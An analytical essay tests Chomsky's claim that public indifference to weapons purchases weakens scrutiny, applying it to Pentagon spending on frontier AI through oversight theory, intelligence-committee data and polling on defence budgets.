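# Public attention and the scrutiny of military AI spending: testing Chomsky's claim

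## What did Chomsky claim about public attention and military spending?

Military Keynesianism is the use of military spending to sustain demand and industry in the wider economy. A government that practises it buys weapons partly for defence and partly for the orders, wages and research that the purchases bring. Economists have argued since the 1940s over whether this works. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of American foreign policy, was more interested in why governments and companies might prefer it. One reason, he wrote in 1993, is that people care about hospitals and roads but have no view on which missile the state should buy.

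Chomsky had missiles and fighter aircraft in mind. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) now also buys frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available, and compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run them. If these purchases get no more public attention than missiles do, and if public attention is what keeps spending under control, then AI spending in the defence budget should get less scrutiny than AI spending elsewhere. Both conditions need evidence, and Chomsky did not quite claim the second.

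### Military Keynesianism before Chomsky

Military Keynesianism is named after the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who recommended public spending to create jobs but did not recommend spending on arms. In an open letter published in The New York Times on 31 December 1933, he urged President Franklin Roosevelt to expand public works with borrowed money (Edwards, 2018, *Keynes on the Sequencing of Economic Policy*). Keynes (1933) observed in *An Open Letter to President Roosevelt* that war had always brought intense industrial activity, and that orthodox finance had treated it as the only respectable excuse for creating jobs through public spending. He wanted Roosevelt to use the same technique for peaceful ends.

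In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michal Kalecki asked why business leaders resisted government spending that would raise their own profits. When a government borrows to build schools or subsidise consumption, the people who receive the money spend it, which raises demand further and increases firms' profits. Yet in the depression of the 1930s, big business opposed such programmes everywhere except in Nazi Germany. Kalecki gave three reasons. First, as long as jobs depend on private investment, governments must avoid anything that shakes business confidence, and public spending would take away the influence this gives business. Second, business leaders dislike what the money buys, since public investment might spread into transport and utilities, and consumption subsidies violate the principle that people should earn their living. Third, lasting full employment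 would make workers less afraid of dismissal and undermine factory discipline. Kalecki argued that fascism removed all three objections by putting the state under the joint control of big business and the party, concentrating spending on armaments and suppressing the unions.

In the 1943 article, Kalecki gave hospitals, schools and highways as examples of public projects that do not compete with business. He thought business leaders found such projects fairly easy to accept, but he worried that governments would run out of them. Later writers have sometimes read more into the article than it says. An essay from Foreign Policy In Focus, an American commentary site, credits Kalecki with the view that private capital prefers military spending because it brings profits without competing with ordinary business. Chomsky, by contrast, later used hospitals and roads as examples of the spending that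 business fears. Kalecki wrote nothing about whether the public notices what the state buys.

After the war, American economists took up the idea. Sumner Slichter of Harvard told a convention of bankers in October 1949 that Cold War spending made a severe depression "difficult to conceive". The Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued that arms were the only thing the American government could spend enough on to prevent stagnation. In a 1971 lecture quoted in Monthly Review's *The U.S. Imperial Triangle and Military Spending*, Joan Robinson, a younger colleague of Keynes, similarly said that armaments are the most convenient thing for a government to buy. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, disagreed, arguing for decades that the military drained civilian industry of capital and engineers. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the debate remains unresolved.

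### The argument of 1993 and its earlier version

Chomsky (1993) made his argument in *“Mandate for Change,” or Business as Usual*, published in the February issue of Z Magazine, a left-wing American monthly, as Bill Clinton was taking office. The article is mainly about Clinton, from whom Chomsky expected little change. Its passage on military spending starts from the premise that advanced industry cannot survive without public support. Chomsky thought American planners had learned this from the Depression and the wartime command economy. After 1945 the support came through what he called the Pentagon system, meaning the budgets of the Defense Department, the Department of Energy (which makes nuclear weapons) and NASA.

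Chomsky then explains why planners would choose military spending when they could have built hospitals. He argues that the taxpayer carries much of the cost of research and development, and that the armed forces provide a guaranteed market for surplus output, which gives managers a cushion. Arms purchases neither redistribute income nor interfere with managers, whereas a state that produces something useful may undercut a private seller. If a military project yields a marketable product, the company keeps it. The system also suits high technology, because armed forces want computers, electronics and aircraft. Finally, social spending "may well arouse public interest and participation", which Chomsky somewhat sarcastically calls a threat of democracy, while the public "has no opinion about the choice of missiles and high-tech fighter planes".

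He had made the case more fully four years earlier, in talks at Rowe, Massachusetts, on 15 and 16 April 1989, published in *Understanding Power*. He starts from the textbook point that a given sum of public money stimulates the economy about equally whether it buys jets or houses, and adds that social spending may do it better. A preference for arms therefore needs a political explanation. He mentions the freedom of managers, but says public participation is probably the more serious problem for private power. He argues that people want a say when the government builds a school or a hospital, because it affects their lives, but when it announces a Stealth bomber, "nobody has any opinions". People who get a taste for planning, he says, form organisations and would probably go on to demand a share of the profits.

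The 1989 talk differs from the 1993 printed version in two ways that matter for any test of the claim. In the printed version, participation is one of several advantages, while in the talk Chomsky ranks it above the freedom of managers. He also gives two separate reasons for the silence in the talk, that a bomber does not touch most people's lives and that most people do not have "the foggiest idea" about aircraft design. Better disclosure or journalism might cure the ignorance but would do little about the lack of interest.

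Chomsky's evidence for the economic reasons is quite strong. The endnotes to *Understanding Power* include a Business Week article of 12 February 1949 on the "tremendous difference" between stimulus through welfare and stimulus through arms. The article explained that a company treats a munitions order much like an order from a private customer, whereas welfare and public works create new institutions, redistribute income and shift demand from one industry to another. These reasons are close to Chomsky's own. In the 1993 article, he says the trade journal Steel called President Truman's cold-war spending a "magic formula for almost endless good times" in 1948. The endnotes instead attribute the phrase to U.S. News and World Report of 26 May 1950, which was describing what government planners believed. Unless Steel printed the same words two years earlier, the 1993 attribution is wrong, though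 the quotation still supports his point.

Chomsky offers little support for the claim about attention. None of the business-press lines he quotes in 1993 concerns public indifference to weapons, and he cites no survey on the question in either version. The closest support in the endnotes is the historian Frank Kofsky's work on the aircraft makers of 1948. Their executives wanted federal money but feared that taxpayers who learned how much the industry owed them might demand its nationalisation. In January 1948 Stuart Symington, the first Secretary of the Air Force, remarked that "the word to talk was not 'subsidy'; the word to talk was 'security'". This shows officials and companies hiding a subsidy behind a popular purpose, but not whether people took any interest in the aircraft themselves.

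The argument also circulates online in an extract from the "Mandate for Change" article, titled "The Pentagon System" and credited to Z Magazine (1993). The extract's wording matches the article's, but it omits the opening pages and most of a discussion of the American landing in Somalia. In the opening, Chomsky reports that considerable majorities in the 1980s favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons and preferred social spending to military spending. In the Somalia pages, he describes Pentagon officials who courted television coverage when their budget was under pressure. Chomsky thought Americans ignored the choice of hardware, but a reader of the extract alone could easily conclude that he thought they ignored the military altogether.

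Encyclopaedia summaries of military Keynesianism often add to the quotation that a public with little interest in the details of spending leaves the state more discretion over it. Chomsky did not say this in 1989 or write it in 1993. In his account, the gains go mainly to corporate managers and owners, and to anyone who wants the population to stay passive. Discretion is different from these gains because it means that officials can choose a supplier, pay for a system and renew the contract with fewer people checking. The inference is reasonable, but it needs a link that Chomsky does not supply, because legislators and auditors also check defence budgets. Theories of oversight disagree about how hard they work when no voter is watching.

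### Fear about the total, silence about the items

Chomsky's account contains a tension. He holds that fear secured most of the public's consent to military spending. He cites Senator Arthur Vandenberg's view that the Truman administration had to "scare hell out of the American people", and he lists the enemies that officials promoted in the 1980s as the Soviet threat lost its force, from Libya's leader Muammar Qaddafi to drug traffickers. Public salience means how much an issue matters to people and holds their attention, whichever side they take. Frightened people pay attention, so the Soviet threat was highly salient by this definition.

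Two sources cited in the endnotes to *Understanding Power* likewise describe a public with opinions. The 1950 U.S. News article compares the Cold War to a tap: when the planners turn it, "the public clamors for more arms spending". In 1968 a vice-president of the aerospace company LTV told The Washington Post that politicians could not sell spending on Harlem and Watts, two poor Black neighbourhoods, but could sell self-preservation.

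The two halves of Chomsky's claim fit together if fear determines the size of the military budget and hardly anyone looks at what is in it. Chomsky doesn't say this outright, but it is the most sensible reading, and he offers one piece of evidence for it. He reports that shortly before the 1992 election, fewer than a quarter of Americans in an academic study could name military spending as the largest part of the federal budget. Almost half chose foreign aid, so people could evidently worry about the Russians without knowing how the government spent its money.

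Some of Chomsky's own evidence is harder to reconcile with this claim. In *On US Military Budgets*, an interview by Chomsky and Shorr (1996), he says that the public opposed a larger Pentagon budget by about six to one while the budget was rising. In the 1993 article he says something similar about the North American Free Trade Agreement. The press and politicians had barely discussed it, yet 60 percent of the public had an opinion, nearly two to one against, and this made no difference to the presidential campaign. So people can form views on remote and technical subjects, and politicians can disregard them. If a six-to-one majority did not stop the total budget from rising, silence about individual weapons may not be what gives officials their freedom. A defender of Chomsky could fairly reply that the majority held its opinion weakly, and that politicians respond to the salience of an issue,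 meaning how much voters care about it, rather than to the opinions they give pollsters.

Chomsky also doubted that the arrangement would last. In *Sixties Radical*, an interview from late 1992 (Chomsky and Chepesiuk, 1995), he said, "You can't hide things behind the Pentagon anymore," and in 1993 he wrote that "the old game is ending." He argued that the Soviet pretext had gone and that people in economic trouble had less patience with arms budgets. Foreign competitors designed directly for the commercial market, while American firms waited for spin-offs from weapons and space projects. Leading industries were also shifting towards biotechnology, and nobody could plausibly pass off seeds and drugs as defence. Clinton's campaign had promised to stop relying on "trickle-down technology from the military" and planned to shift at least $30 billion of Pentagon research money to civilian technology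 over four years.

By February 1996 Chomsky had changed his view. Military spending was about 85 percent of its Cold War average and rising, and he told Shorr in an interview that supporters of industrial policy still wanted it hidden and still used the Pentagon to hide it. His 1993 forecast was at best premature, but it shows that he thought the cover depended on a threat that people believe in and a technology that can pass as military. Computers had always met the second condition, and the Star Wars missile-defence programme, which he regarded as an industrial subsidy, paid for a good deal of computing research.

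### A version that evidence can test

"Scrutiny" covers several activities, and public attention need not affect them all in the same way. Legislative scrutiny is examination by elected members and their staff, through hearings, changes to individual budget lines, conditions on funding and reporting requirements. Public scrutiny comes from the press, campaign groups and citizens, and depends on what the government discloses. Technical scrutiny is independent testing and auditing to check whether a system works and is safe. For example, a committee can closely examine a secret programme that the press has never heard of, and a famous weapon can enter service after poor testing.

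In the United States, legislative scrutiny follows the yearly budget. The president sends Congress a request that divides the defence budget into a long list of programmes. The armed services committees of the House and Senate then draft the authorisation act, which sets defence policy and recommends how much each programme should get. The appropriations committees draft a separate bill that provides the money for most programmes for the fiscal year beginning on 1 October. At both steps, members can question officials, cut or raise a programme's funding, or forbid a use of the funds. Some money is instead approved through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass mandatory spending by a simple majority, outside the yearly appropriations bills. When spending its funds, the Pentagon can also sign an "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most federal procurement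 rules and often used for prototypes and software.

Chomsky's remark and the later gloss about discretion make four linked claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. *People attend less to military items than to civilian ones.* Chomsky asserts this for missiles and aircraft. The thing to measure is salience, since a person with no interest in a subject may still give a pollster an answer.
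2. *Inattention reduces scrutiny.* This is the gloss. It could hold for the press and fail for a congressional committee whose members have factories in their districts or a professional interest in the subject.
3. *Military AI is such an item.* Few voters could compare two models or two data centres, which makes AI resemble the missile. But AI is also a subject that people meet at work and in the news, as they never met a guidance system, and military uses of it may borrow some of that attention.
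4. *Civilian AI spending would meet more scrutiny.* Hospitals are the wrong comparison here. The right one is public money for similar models and computing power in civilian hands, together with safety-relevant AI spending, which is public money for testing, evaluating or making AI systems safer. Research grants and testing institutes may be just as obscure to most voters as a missile contract, and if their budgets pass with equally few questions, the military label explains very little.

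## Why might public inattention weaken control of spending, and what else might?

Chomsky did not explain how voters' indifference to missiles would change what a congressional committee does. Political scientists have studied that link since the 1980s, mostly in policy areas other than defence. They usually start from the fact that members of Congress want to be re-elected and have far too little time to examine everything the executive branch does. Members therefore choose what to examine based on who complains, who is watching and how much work an inquiry takes.

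### Who raises the alarm

In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz challenged the common view that Congress neglects its duty to oversee federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight, which Johnson (2003) describes in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Members then respond to complaints and press reports. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress relied mainly on fire alarms, which are less work for it because outsiders look for the violations.

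Fire-alarm oversight can work without an attentive public if somebody knows about a decision, loses by it and can get a hearing. If a government closes a hospital, the patients, the nurses and the local newspaper all qualify. If the Pentagon buys targeting software, the people most exposed to its errors may live abroad and have no representative in Congress. The most likely complainants at home are a losing bidder, an employee of the supplier or a campaign group. On this theory, public inattention weakens control only if they are silent too.

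Later research suggests that Congress does more patrolling than McCubbins and Schwartz allowed. Johnson reports data from Joel Aberbach showing that patrols overtook alarms in the domestic fields Aberbach studied. Aberbach attributed the change to voters, who after Vietnam and Watergate wanted Congress to repair existing programmes before starting new ones. Members could then win credit by looking for problems themselves, so even the patrols depended partly on public opinion. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised.

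Much congressional oversight is invisible from outside. Contact between congressional staff and agency officials was the most frequent method on Aberbach's list, ahead of outside evaluations and hearings. Officials may also drop a plan because they expect a hostile hearing, which leaves no trace. A programme that has never had a hearing may still have had some oversight, and a count of hearings will miss it.

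### Attention, complexity and business influence

The political scientist Gormley argued in 1986 that regulatory politics varies with an issue's salience and complexity. Salient and fairly simple issues produce "hearing room" politics, led by elected members and citizens' groups. Salient but complex issues produce "operating room" politics, in which politicians care about the outcome but need experts to reach it. Complex issues that few people care about go to the "board room", where companies and officials settle them. Simple and obscure issues are left to front-line staff, in "street-level" politics.

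The missile in Chomsky's example belongs to "board room" politics, the category for complex subjects that get little public attention. Military AI probably starts there too. A public controversy could move it to "operating room" politics, the category for complex subjects that get a lot of attention, because the attention wouldn't make military AI any simpler. Legislators would then want answers that only specialists could give them, and many of those specialists work for the suppliers.

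Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Although takeovers lead to layoffs and reorganisations, the public seldom follows the rules that govern them, and parties and legislatures mostly stay out of the issue. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), he sums up his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

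Culpepper explained the mechanism more fully in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). Governments often leave obscure questions to committees of experts. Companies appoint many of the members, some of whom are managers themselves. This favours business, and nobody objects while the issue stays obscure, unless companies disagree with one another. Media coverage is the main corrective, because voters influence a government only when it believes they are paying attention. The theory fits defence procurement in several respects, since the subject is technical and the suppliers hold much of the expertise. But Culpepper measured who gets their way over market rules, not how closely a legislature examines a budget, and a contractor can get its way even after a thorough inquiry.

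Discretion, the advantage that encyclopaedia summaries add to Chomsky's argument, has been harder to measure. Lavertu (2013) came closest in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*. He compared the proportion of provisions that delegate decisions to the executive in 247 significant American laws from 1947 to 1992 with Gallup surveys that asked people to name the country's most important problem. By one measure, laws on low-attention issues contained 48 percent more delegating provisions than laws on high-attention issues. Usual attention to an issue accounted for most of the relationship, and attention when Congress passed the law mattered much less.

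Lavertu thinks interest groups are the most likely reason. They want the details fixed in the law if they expect the public to keep watching and possibly intervene against them later, but they can accept a vague law and bargain with officials afterwards if they expect the public to forget. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. An industry lobbyist estimated that the Act settled at most a quarter of the details, and a consumer lobbyist feared that public outrage would fade once regulators began writing the rules.

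This is the best statistical support for the idea that inattention gives officials more freedom. It does not show that inattention reduces scrutiny, because Congress can delegate a decision and then closely watch what an agency does with it. The data cover 19 broad policy issues, so they could measure how much Americans worried about defence in general, but not whether anyone cared about a particular missile, which is what matters for Chomsky's argument. If the pattern carries over to military AI, a few weeks of scandal should change less than years of steady public interest.

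### A toy example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how attention and expertise interact. It assumes that a legislator opens an inquiry when the share of voters who would notice it, multiplied by the value of their approval, exceeds the political effort an investigation would take. Value and effort are measured in the same arbitrary units.

| Case | Share who would notice | Value of approval | Expected gain | Cost | Inquiry? |
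|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital closure | 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Targeting-software contract | 0.005 | 50 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| Same contract, with specialist staff | 0.005 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Yes |

At a cost of 4, the legislator investigates only if more than 8 percent of voters would notice, and far fewer would notice the software contract. Staff who already understand the software, know the programme office and can read the contract reduce the cost of an inquiry. If they reduce it to 0.2, even a tiny electoral reward is enough to justify investigating, so an expert committee can scrutinise spending that the public ignores.

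*Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, an article based on records of committee hearings, argues that committees hold hearings mainly when an agency wants different policies than they do and when hearings take few resources. This gives some support for including resources in the toy example, but the example leaves out disagreement over policy. A member who opposes autonomous weapons, or who belongs to the party out of power, may investigate a contract that no voter has heard of.

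Expertise does not guarantee hard questions either. Aberbach found that most oversight takes place in a "general advocacy context", where members tend to examine programmes they broadly support. Committee members may know a weapon well because they want more of it.

### What intelligence oversight shows

American intelligence agencies are a useful case because almost no voter follows what they buy. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argues that members of Congress gain so little from overseeing intelligence that they have kept their own committees weak. She and Julie Quinn called this problem an "electoral disconnection" in 2010. In a 2011 essay, *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart counted the hearings of fifteen committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in every sample year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence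 Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for Banking.

Zegart attributes much of this to voters and interest groups. Foreign policy came last among the issues that voters named as most important in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. Only 4 percent of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with it. Intelligence attracts even less interest, and members of Congress who serve on intelligence committees cannot tell constituents much about the work. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that serving on these committees does not help members win local projects such as paved roads.

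Her own figures complicate this explanation. Foreign policy also ranks low with voters, yet in 2005 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held more hearings than Energy and Commerce, whose subjects affect people's daily lives. The Iraq war may account for some of those hearings, but voter indifference alone cannot explain why one committee on foreign matters held 104 hearings and another held 23. Secrecy and expertise are the obvious candidates for other explanations.

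The armed services committees, which authorise defence programmes, appear to have much more expertise than the intelligence committees. Zegart did not include them in her count of hearings, but she compared their membership and staff. Typically a third or more of the armed services committees' members had served in the military, whereas only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had worked for an intelligence agency. Between 1975 and 2008, 32 percent of House Armed Services Committee members served for ten years or longer, compared with 5 percent on House Intelligence, which has term limits. The staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee grew by 59 percent from 1977 to 2007, while the Senate Intelligence Committee's shrank from 40 people to 34.

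The appropriators who provide the money are in a worse position. In fiscal 2010 the Senate's defence subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member, compared with a median of $25 billion across the Senate's appropriations subcommittees. According to Senator Kit Bond, the subcommittee usually went through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes". In terms of the toy example, almost any question to the Pentagon takes the appropriators a lot of effort, whereas the other committees can ask about software fairly easily.

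Agencies can exploit the difference. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV disclosed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to end a secret satellite programme. The committee specialised in intelligence but did not control the money, and the appropriators had funded the programme anyway. The New York Times reported that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take pictures only by day and in clear weather.

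Small staffs also concentrate on whatever is new. A budget specialist for the Senate Intelligence Committee described this in an internal account from around 1993, which the Federation of American Scientists published in 2013 as *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*. About a dozen full-time budget staff served the committees that authorised and appropriated intelligence spending in both chambers. They examined new initiatives closely, while most continuing programmes "go unscrutinized". If military AI follows this pattern, a first purchase of frontier models should get more questions than a fifth renewal, regardless of what the public thinks of either.

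### Four other explanations

Secrecy, fear of a foreign rival, local jobs and lobbying could each weaken scrutiny even if voters were keenly interested in what the Pentagon buys. In the toy calculation, secrecy reduces the number of people who would notice an inquiry and also makes the inquiry harder to carry out. Zegart describes members of Congress who had to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staffer guessed that fewer than half bothered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had been unable to audit the CIA for more than forty years. Secrecy also limits the number of outsiders who can act as fire alarms. The Senate budget specialist whose account the Federation of American Scientists published complained that few outsiders had both lawful access to intelligence programmes and a wish to tell the committees about them.

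Zegart doubts, however, that openness alone would solve the problem. Even if the executive told Congress everything at once, she argues, oversight would probably improve little, because members without expertise would not know what to ask. That is a thought experiment, and the events of 1974 suggest that disclosure can matter a great deal. For most of the early Cold War, Congress largely trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. When the CIA director tried to brief Senator John Stennis on foreign operations in 1973, Johnson writes, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" In late 1974, The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on people inside the United States. Congress tightened the law on covert action within weeks, and both chambers had permanent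 intelligence committees by 1977.

Stennis could have had the information but refused it. Johnson attributes this deference mainly to fear of the Soviet Union, and fear is the second alternative explanation. Frightened voters pay attention, but they may vote against anyone who seems to obstruct the country's defence by opening an inquiry. With AI, the feared rival is China. Officials cite Chinese competition to justify military models, and also civilian chip factories and research.

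The historical evidence that fear weakens scrutiny is mixed. Johnson calls the years from 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, an era of congressional acquiescence, which is consistent with that explanation. But Congress began to take intelligence oversight seriously in 1974, when the Soviet threat had not suddenly changed. Vietnam and Watergate had weakened trust in the executive, and the newspaper reports then prompted Congress to act. Scrutiny also did not revive on its own when the Soviet threat disappeared. Senator Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2002 that Congress should have demanded more of the agencies after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

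Jobs are the third explanation. A contractor that places work in many districts gives many members a reason to protect a programme. A polemical 1997 essay on ZNetwork, the website linked to the magazine that printed Chomsky's article, makes this argument about the B-2 stealth bomber and the F-22 fighter. It says both were assembled in the district of Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, but Northrop assembled the B-2 in California. E. Scott Adler's study of House appropriations from 1959 to 1998, which Zegart cites, provides better evidence. Adler found that half of the subcommittees' members came from districts that stood to gain disproportionately from the spending.

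Local industry can also improve oversight. Members of Congress from Iowa know a great deal about farming because their voters and local organisations teach them, and Zegart thinks oversight suffers because intelligence has no similar constituency. A member who understands a programme well may still refuse to cut it. Even so, jobs have not always protected aircraft from cuts. The Air Force once planned to buy 132 B-2s and ended up with 21. It wanted more than 400 F-22s in 1997 and got fewer than 200, after the Senate sided with President Obama in 2009 and stopped the purchases. Jobs should protect frontier models even less, because their developers employ relatively few people in a handful of cities. Data centres are more widely spread, but they need few workers once they are running.

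Lobbying, the fourth explanation, overlaps with jobs but works through money, access and information. Zegart notes that contractors lobbied openly for the F-22 and for a $40 billion tanker aircraft, while lobbying for secret satellites was lighter and private. When lobbying is open, a programme's opponents can at least learn that it exists. Defence does not look exceptional on campaign money alone. By Zegart's account, only seven of the hundred largest donors in the two decades before 2009 were groups concerned with foreign policy, though those figures predate the rise of the AI companies.

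The structure of the AI industry could strengthen or weaken control of spending. Culpepper observes that individual companies, above all the technology giants, have overtaken business associations as political actors. Companies that act alone can come into conflict with each other. A developer that loses a Pentagon contract has the knowledge to criticise the winner's product and a financial reason to take its criticism to Congress. If every large developer gets a share of the work, Congress loses this critic, who could have served as a fire alarm even without public interest.

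### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations predict that some military AI spending will pass with few questions, so finding such a case does little to show which is right. They differ in which programmes they predict will escape scrutiny and in what would lead to more questions.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Public inattention | Equally obscure civilian programmes get equally little scrutiny. Questions increase when voters take a lasting interest, even if nothing else changes. |
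| Secrecy | Scrutiny drops where classification begins. Members question the open part of a programme normally and leave the secret part alone, however famous it is. |
| Fear of China | Scrutiny is weak even when public attention is high. Civilian AI money gets the same easy passage when its supporters present it as part of a race with China. |
| Jobs across districts | Support follows the map of contracts and crosses party lines. Congress cuts software more readily than aircraft. |
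| Lobbying | Scrutiny depends on whether suppliers agree. A losing bidder can trigger an inquiry into a contract that no voter has heard of. |

Committee expertise matters for all of these explanations. If an armed services committee rewrites an obscure AI programme line by line, public inattention may do little harm to legislative scrutiny, though the press and campaign groups might miss the programme completely.

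Weak control of spending may also be a cause of public inattention, as well as a result of it. The ZNetwork essay argues that the military and its contractors are powerful enough to keep their budgets out of public debate. Its main example is the B-2, which Chomsky had mentioned in 1989. In August 1997 the GAO reported that the bomber deteriorated in rain and heat and that its radar could not distinguish a rain cloud from a mountainside. By the essay's account, politicians and journalists took the news lightly, and further money for the aircraft was still under consideration. The findings were available in newspapers, so secrecy does not explain the muted reaction. Inattention might explain it, but so might the contractor's influence, and the B-2 case alone is not enough to tell which. The order of events can help, because if public attention leads to tighter control, press reports should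 come before new laws, as they did in 1974.

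## Do people pay less attention to defence spending and military AI?

Gallup has asked Americans since 1969 whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence. In February 2024, 29 percent said too little, 35 percent said too much, 33 percent said about right and only 3 percent had no opinion, according to Gallup's polling trends page *Military and National Defense*.

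Chomsky was talking about the choice of missiles and fighter planes, so these figures don't refute him. They show that people have views on military spending, but someone can hold a firm view on the total without having thought about what it buys. Pollsters have asked about the total for decades and much less often about particular purchases, so surveys test the claim well for the whole budget but poorly for a single weapon.

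### How closely people follow the total

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared public opinion to a thermostat. He reasoned that people want more defence spending when the current level is below the one they prefer. If the government raises spending, that gap shrinks and fewer people ask for more, just as a thermostat turns off the heat once the room is warm. This can happen only if people notice, at least roughly, what the government has done.

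Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested this with American data from 1977 to 1991, mostly from the General Social Survey. Interviewers asked whether the country was spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on the military, and asked the same about education, health, the environment, big cities and welfare. Wlezien subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" to get net support for more spending. He then related yearly changes in net support to the growth of appropriations after inflation. For defence he also allowed for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. With those attitudes steady, his estimate comes to

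change in net support = 11.5 − 2.7 × (percentage growth in defence appropriations).

A frozen budget therefore raised net support by 11.5 points, and a 10 percent increase cut it by 15.5. Each 1 percent increase across the five social programmes lowered net support for them by only 0.18 points, compared with 2.7 for defence. When Wlezien matched each programme with its own appropriations, he found a reliable response only for welfare.

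Wlezien found that Americans adjusted their views to the defence budget but showed no reliable reaction to what Congress appropriated for health or education, which is nearly the reverse of what Chomsky's contrast between missiles and hospitals suggests. He attributes the difference to information about the defence budget being easier to find than information about particular social programmes. People responded to defence spending across levels of education, whereas the better educated responded more to social spending. He had only fifteen yearly observations for defence, though leaving out the large increases of 1981 and 1982 barely changed the estimate.

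His results also suggest that people pay less attention to narrower categories of spending. They noticed changes in social spending as a whole but mostly missed changes in the budgets of separate programmes. If they missed changes in the education budget, they probably missed individual education contracts too, so when people overlook a missile contract, the reason may have little to do with its being military.

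*Representing Defense*, a statistical study of five democracies, including the United States, found the thermostat pattern in all of them. It also found that public support for defence spending was the most consistent influence on defence budgets, which suggests that politicians respond to public opinion.

The best estimate in dollars comes from Bartels (1991), *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, which studied the first year of Ronald Reagan's military build-up. In the 1980 National Election Study, people in 108 congressional districts placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from greatly decreasing defence spending to greatly increasing it. The average position favoured an increase in 107 of the districts. Bartels used three House votes from late 1981 to estimate how much each representative wanted to spend, and related this to opinion in the district. He allowed for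 party, taxes, Pentagon spending in the state and Reagan's local popularity.

One point on the scale was associated with about $13 billion more in a representative's preferred budget, with a standard error of about $6 billion. Bartels estimated that, across the House, public opinion added about $16 billion to an appropriation of just under $200 billion, roughly the entire real increase for the year. Representatives in safe seats responded almost as strongly as those who had barely won, so fear of losing the next election cannot be the only reason members respond to public opinion.

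Bartels acknowledged that the year was unusual. Iran was holding American hostages, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and about a third of the public named defence or foreign policy as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's surveys, 51 percent said in January 1981 that the country spent too little on defence, but by November 1982 only 16 percent said so and 41 percent said it spent too much. "Too much" remained by far the more common of the two answers through 1986. Yet defence spending grew by 40 percent in real terms over Reagan's first five years. Congress apparently responded quickly when the public wanted more spending and much more slowly when it wanted less, which fits Chomsky's complaint about politicians who ignored a six-to-one majority against a larger budget.

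These studies also do not show whether the public or officials led the changes in spending. If officials frighten voters, as the 1950 U.S. News article described, and Congress then gives voters what they ask for, opinion and budgets will move together even though officials prompted the change.

Most Americans still have a view on the total defence budget. On 25–27 July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens about raising the Defense Department's budget from $891 billion in 2026 to $1.14 trillion in 2027. Thirty percent favoured the increase, 55 percent opposed it, and about 15 percent had no view. People can oppose a larger budget and still be satisfied with the armed forces. In February 2026, half of Gallup's respondents thought the national defence was about as strong as it should be, and 31 percent thought it was too weak.

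### What people know, and what they choose when told

People can hold a view on the defence budget without knowing much about it. In April 2012 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 665 randomly selected Americans. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Closer Look at How the Public Views Defense Spending*, 65 percent were surprised at how large the defence budget was compared with other discretionary spending (the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year). Sixty percent were surprised at how it compared with past levels.

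The Maryland researchers also gave respondents neutral information about current spending and the arguments that advocates were making, then let them set their own figures for the main areas. Ordinary polls had asked only whether people supported a cut, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2012), a partner in the project. Respondents cut the budget by 18 percent on average, The Washington Times (2012) reported, with Republicans cutting 12 percent and Democrats 22.

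The programme repeated the exercise between December 2015 and February 2016 with 7,126 registered voters, including a national sample of 4,789. Program for Public Consultation (2016) called the method a "policymaking simulation" because it puts respondents in a legislator's position and presents both sides before they decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a majority this time cut the base budget, which excludes war costs, from about $509 billion to $497 billion. The 2012 figure is an average and the 2016 figure is a level that a majority supported, so the smaller cut does not necessarily mean that opinion had shifted.

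The 2016 exercise also asked about the F-35, a high-tech fighter plane. Chomsky said the public has no opinion on such planes. Respondents learned that cancelling the F-35 and upgrading existing fighters would save $6 billion that year and $97 billion through 2037. According to a copy of the results published by the Peace Economy Project, 54 percent then favoured cancelling it.

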